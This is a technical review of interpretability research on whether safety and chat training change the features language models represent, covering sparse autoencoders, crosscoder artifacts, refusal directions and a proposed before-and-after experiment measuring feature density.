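Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers found early on that SAEs trained on base models also reconstruct the activations of their chat versions, and attributed this to the two models having similar activations.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested this on six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the variance the SAEs left unexplained by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. Most of the loss of fit therefore came from the change in text rather than the training. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than those transferred from the base models, despite using only a quarter as much training text.

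Galichin and colleagues propose that chat training mainly changes when existing features activate. They looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the base and chat models' activations differed most. Of the latents active in either model on these tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both, yet the base SAE captured much of the difference between the models. However, they chose these tokens for their large differences and did not compare the result with random noise of the same size, which might also turn many latents on or off.

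They also studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, where a single direction in the activations largely controls whether the chat model refuses. They tried to rebuild that direction from the 64 base-SAE latents that respond most to harmful requests in the chat model. Only 5 of these were among the 64 that respond most in the base model. The rebuilt direction strongly influenced refusal, but its cosine with the true direction was only 0.51. That leaves about 74% of the true direction's squared length unexplained, some of which could come from a new feature. The experiment therefore shows that existing features contribute to refusal, but doesn't show that they are enough to produce it. Like other tests with frozen SAEs, it measures fit and activation, not density.

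*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows why a study of safety training needs a comparison with other kinds of training. Chopra fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and compared activations and frozen-SAE latents before and after fine-tuning. Each row of the table shows the result of training on 2,000 examples.

| Training task | Cosine of activations, layer 22 | Cosine of latents, layer 22 | Cosine of latents, layer 7 |
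|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 | 0.898 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 | 0.894 |
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.874 |

Safety training changed the latents about as much as training on mathematics did, and less than training on logical inference did. The comparison is rough because Chopra tested each copy on text from its own task. By the cosines in the table, safety training changed layer 7 slightly less than the other tasks did, although Chopra argues from a count of atypical directions of change that it affects early layers unusually strongly.

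The gap between the activation and latent cosines could arise without a hidden reorganisation. Suppose 90% of an activation vector's squared length comes from a part that is the same for every input and in both models. If the overall cosine is 0.98, the remaining parts have a cosine of only 0.8. SAEs subtract a constant before encoding, so their latents mostly reflect the part that varies.

### Features that only look new

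Because a crosscoder is a single SAE for several models, it can have latents for features that only one of them represents. Each latent has a single activation fⱼ for a given input, but a separate direction in each model:

ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + b_chat

A latent whose direction has length zero in the base model appears to be unique to the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two reasons why counting these "chat-only" latents can give the wrong number of features added by chat training.

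Both come from the sparsity penalty in the original crosscoder, which for each latent is proportional to

fⱼ(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖)

Suppose both models represent a feature with strength 1. One shared latent has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1), or 2. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent together also have a penalty of 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The crosscoder can therefore learn two latents for one shared feature, and the chat-only latent will look like a new feature.

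The other error affects features that are weak in the base model. With a penalty of weight λ, the best length for a direction is the feature's true strength minus λ/2, or zero if the result is negative. At λ = 0.2, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model gets a base direction of length zero, even though the base model represents it.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each of 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, they measured how well it also explained the base model's activations. Most were not specific to the chat model. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which replaces the sparsity penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. Splitting a shared feature into two latents then takes up two of the limited number, and no penalty pushes weak directions to zero. Most of the chat-only latents in this crosscoder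 were specific to the chat model. Some respond to particular kinds of harmful request, and others to false statements by the user.

To check whether these latents affect behaviour, the researchers ranked them by how specific they were to the chat model. They then added each half's contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first few tokens of a reply, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap in predictions between the two models, and adding the bottom half closed 6%.

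About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special tokens that mark who is speaking. Much of what looks new after chat training may therefore concern conversation format rather than safety.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even the improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different situations. Researchers also set the total number of latents in advance. A crosscoder can list candidate new features but does not measure density.

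*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) still used the original penalty to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same base models and reasoning data. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features specific to the trained model, and reinforcement learning produced few. The errors that Minder and colleagues found could inflate both counts, perhaps unequally. If the difference is real, the number of features that safety training adds may depend on which method developers use.

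### How training changes refusal and preference

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations during training, so that the model learns to behave well despite the perturbations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied it to the chat version of Llama 2 7B and compared the result with the original chat model and with a version trained on perturbed word embeddings. They calculated the difference between the activations for the harmful and harmless instructions in each of 100 pairs, then found the directions that explained most of the variance in these differences.

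| Model | First direction | Second direction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Trained on perturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

The main change was that a second direction became about four times as important. These directions may partly capture a difference in style, since the harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets.

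This measures direction rather than density. The effect on density could be very small even if refusal now took up a whole extra dimension. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so losing one would raise the number of other features per remaining dimension by about 0.02%.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used six algorithms to train three models, each with three to four billion parameters, on human preferences. They tested how well a linear probe could distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made the answers easier to distinguish, and PPO and SimPO made little difference. DPO and ORPO made them harder to distinguish in two of the three models.

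ORPO also badly damaged one of those models, Llama, whose average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The probe's lower accuracy may simply reflect that damage. DPO left Llama's score almost unchanged, at 6.45, so this kind of damage does not explain DPO's effect.

Sinha and colleagues also trained SAEs, but on only 200,000 tokens, compared with two billion for the base-model SAEs of Galichin and colleagues. Sinha's group reports a dictionary of 4,096 latents, but one of their main examples is latent 15,132, which could not exist in a dictionary of that size. Their SAEs show how strongly chosen latents respond after training, but are not suitable for counting features.

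### The missing count

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have counted features per dimension in a large language model before and after safety training or unlearning. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close. It tracks how often SAE latents for known and unknown entities activate in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B through several unlearning methods, but it does not count the models' features.

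A rough calculation suggests that the change might be small. Safety training does not change the number of dimensions, so density can rise only if the model represents more features. Suppose Gemma 2 2B represents 65,536 features in its 2,304 dimensions, or 28.4 per dimension. Suppose also that chat training adds 3,176 features, one for each chat-only latent in the original crosscoder, and removes none. Density then rises by 4.8%, to 29.8 features per dimension. The Welch bound, which is the smallest possible value of the largest overlap between features, rises only from 0.02046 to 0.02048.

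The true number of features is unknown, and the estimate of how many were added is probably too high because many of those latents were not specific to the chat model. New features would hardly increase the overlaps unless there were a great many of them. New features that are active on most inputs would do more harm.

### A before-and-after experiment

A convincing test would have to detect a change of a few percent and show that safety training caused it. Researchers could take a model of about two billion parameters and train three copies to refuse harmful requests and three others on harmless conversations in the same format, with the same number of steps, learning rate and weight decay. Having three copies of each kind would show how much the results vary between runs.

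The copies should also be equally capable, since a failing model can be easier for an SAE to reconstruct. The researchers could compare checkpoints with the same loss on general text and similar benchmark scores. For unlearning, they could use facts about fictional authors and add a reference model that never learned the facts to be forgotten.

They would then train new SAEs on the original model and all six copies, using the same text for each. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows that, in a toy model, SAEs merge concepts that often occur together in their training data, so different text could make latents look more polysemantic even if the model had not changed. It also finds that most of the usual measures of polysemanticity fail a basic test of validity, so the experiment should not depend on any one of them.

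With four sizes of SAE and five random seeds for each size, the seven models would need 140 SAEs per layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) gives further evidence that the seed matters. It reports an attempt to translate graphs of how latents influence one another from one seed's SAE to another's. The translation scored only 0.57, where 1 is perfect, even when each latent could be rewritten as a combination of up to 32 latents from the other SAE.

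As with retrained pruned models, the main measurement would be how many latents per dimension the SAEs need to reach a given quality. To check its sensitivity, the researchers could randomly project the original model's activations from 2,304 dimensions down to 2,194, which raises features per dimension by 5% if the features survive. If that increase did not show up in the measurement, finding no effect of safety training would be only weak evidence that there is none.

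Researchers could check this without SAEs by using probes for a few hundred labelled concepts and measuring how strongly each probe responds when its concept is absent but others are present. They should also count concepts per neuron, using the same examples before and after training. The table shows how they could interpret the results.

| Safety-trained copies compared with neutrally trained ones | Most likely explanation |
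|---|---|
| Frozen SAEs fit worse, but new SAEs need no more latents | Features moved or became active in different situations |
| New SAEs need more latents, and probes show more interference | The model packs its features more densely |
| New SAEs need more latents, but probes show no more interference | New features use dimensions that the model had left spare |
| Neurons respond to more concepts, but SAEs and probes show no change | Features spread over more neurons |
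| No difference | Any change from the original comes from further training in general |
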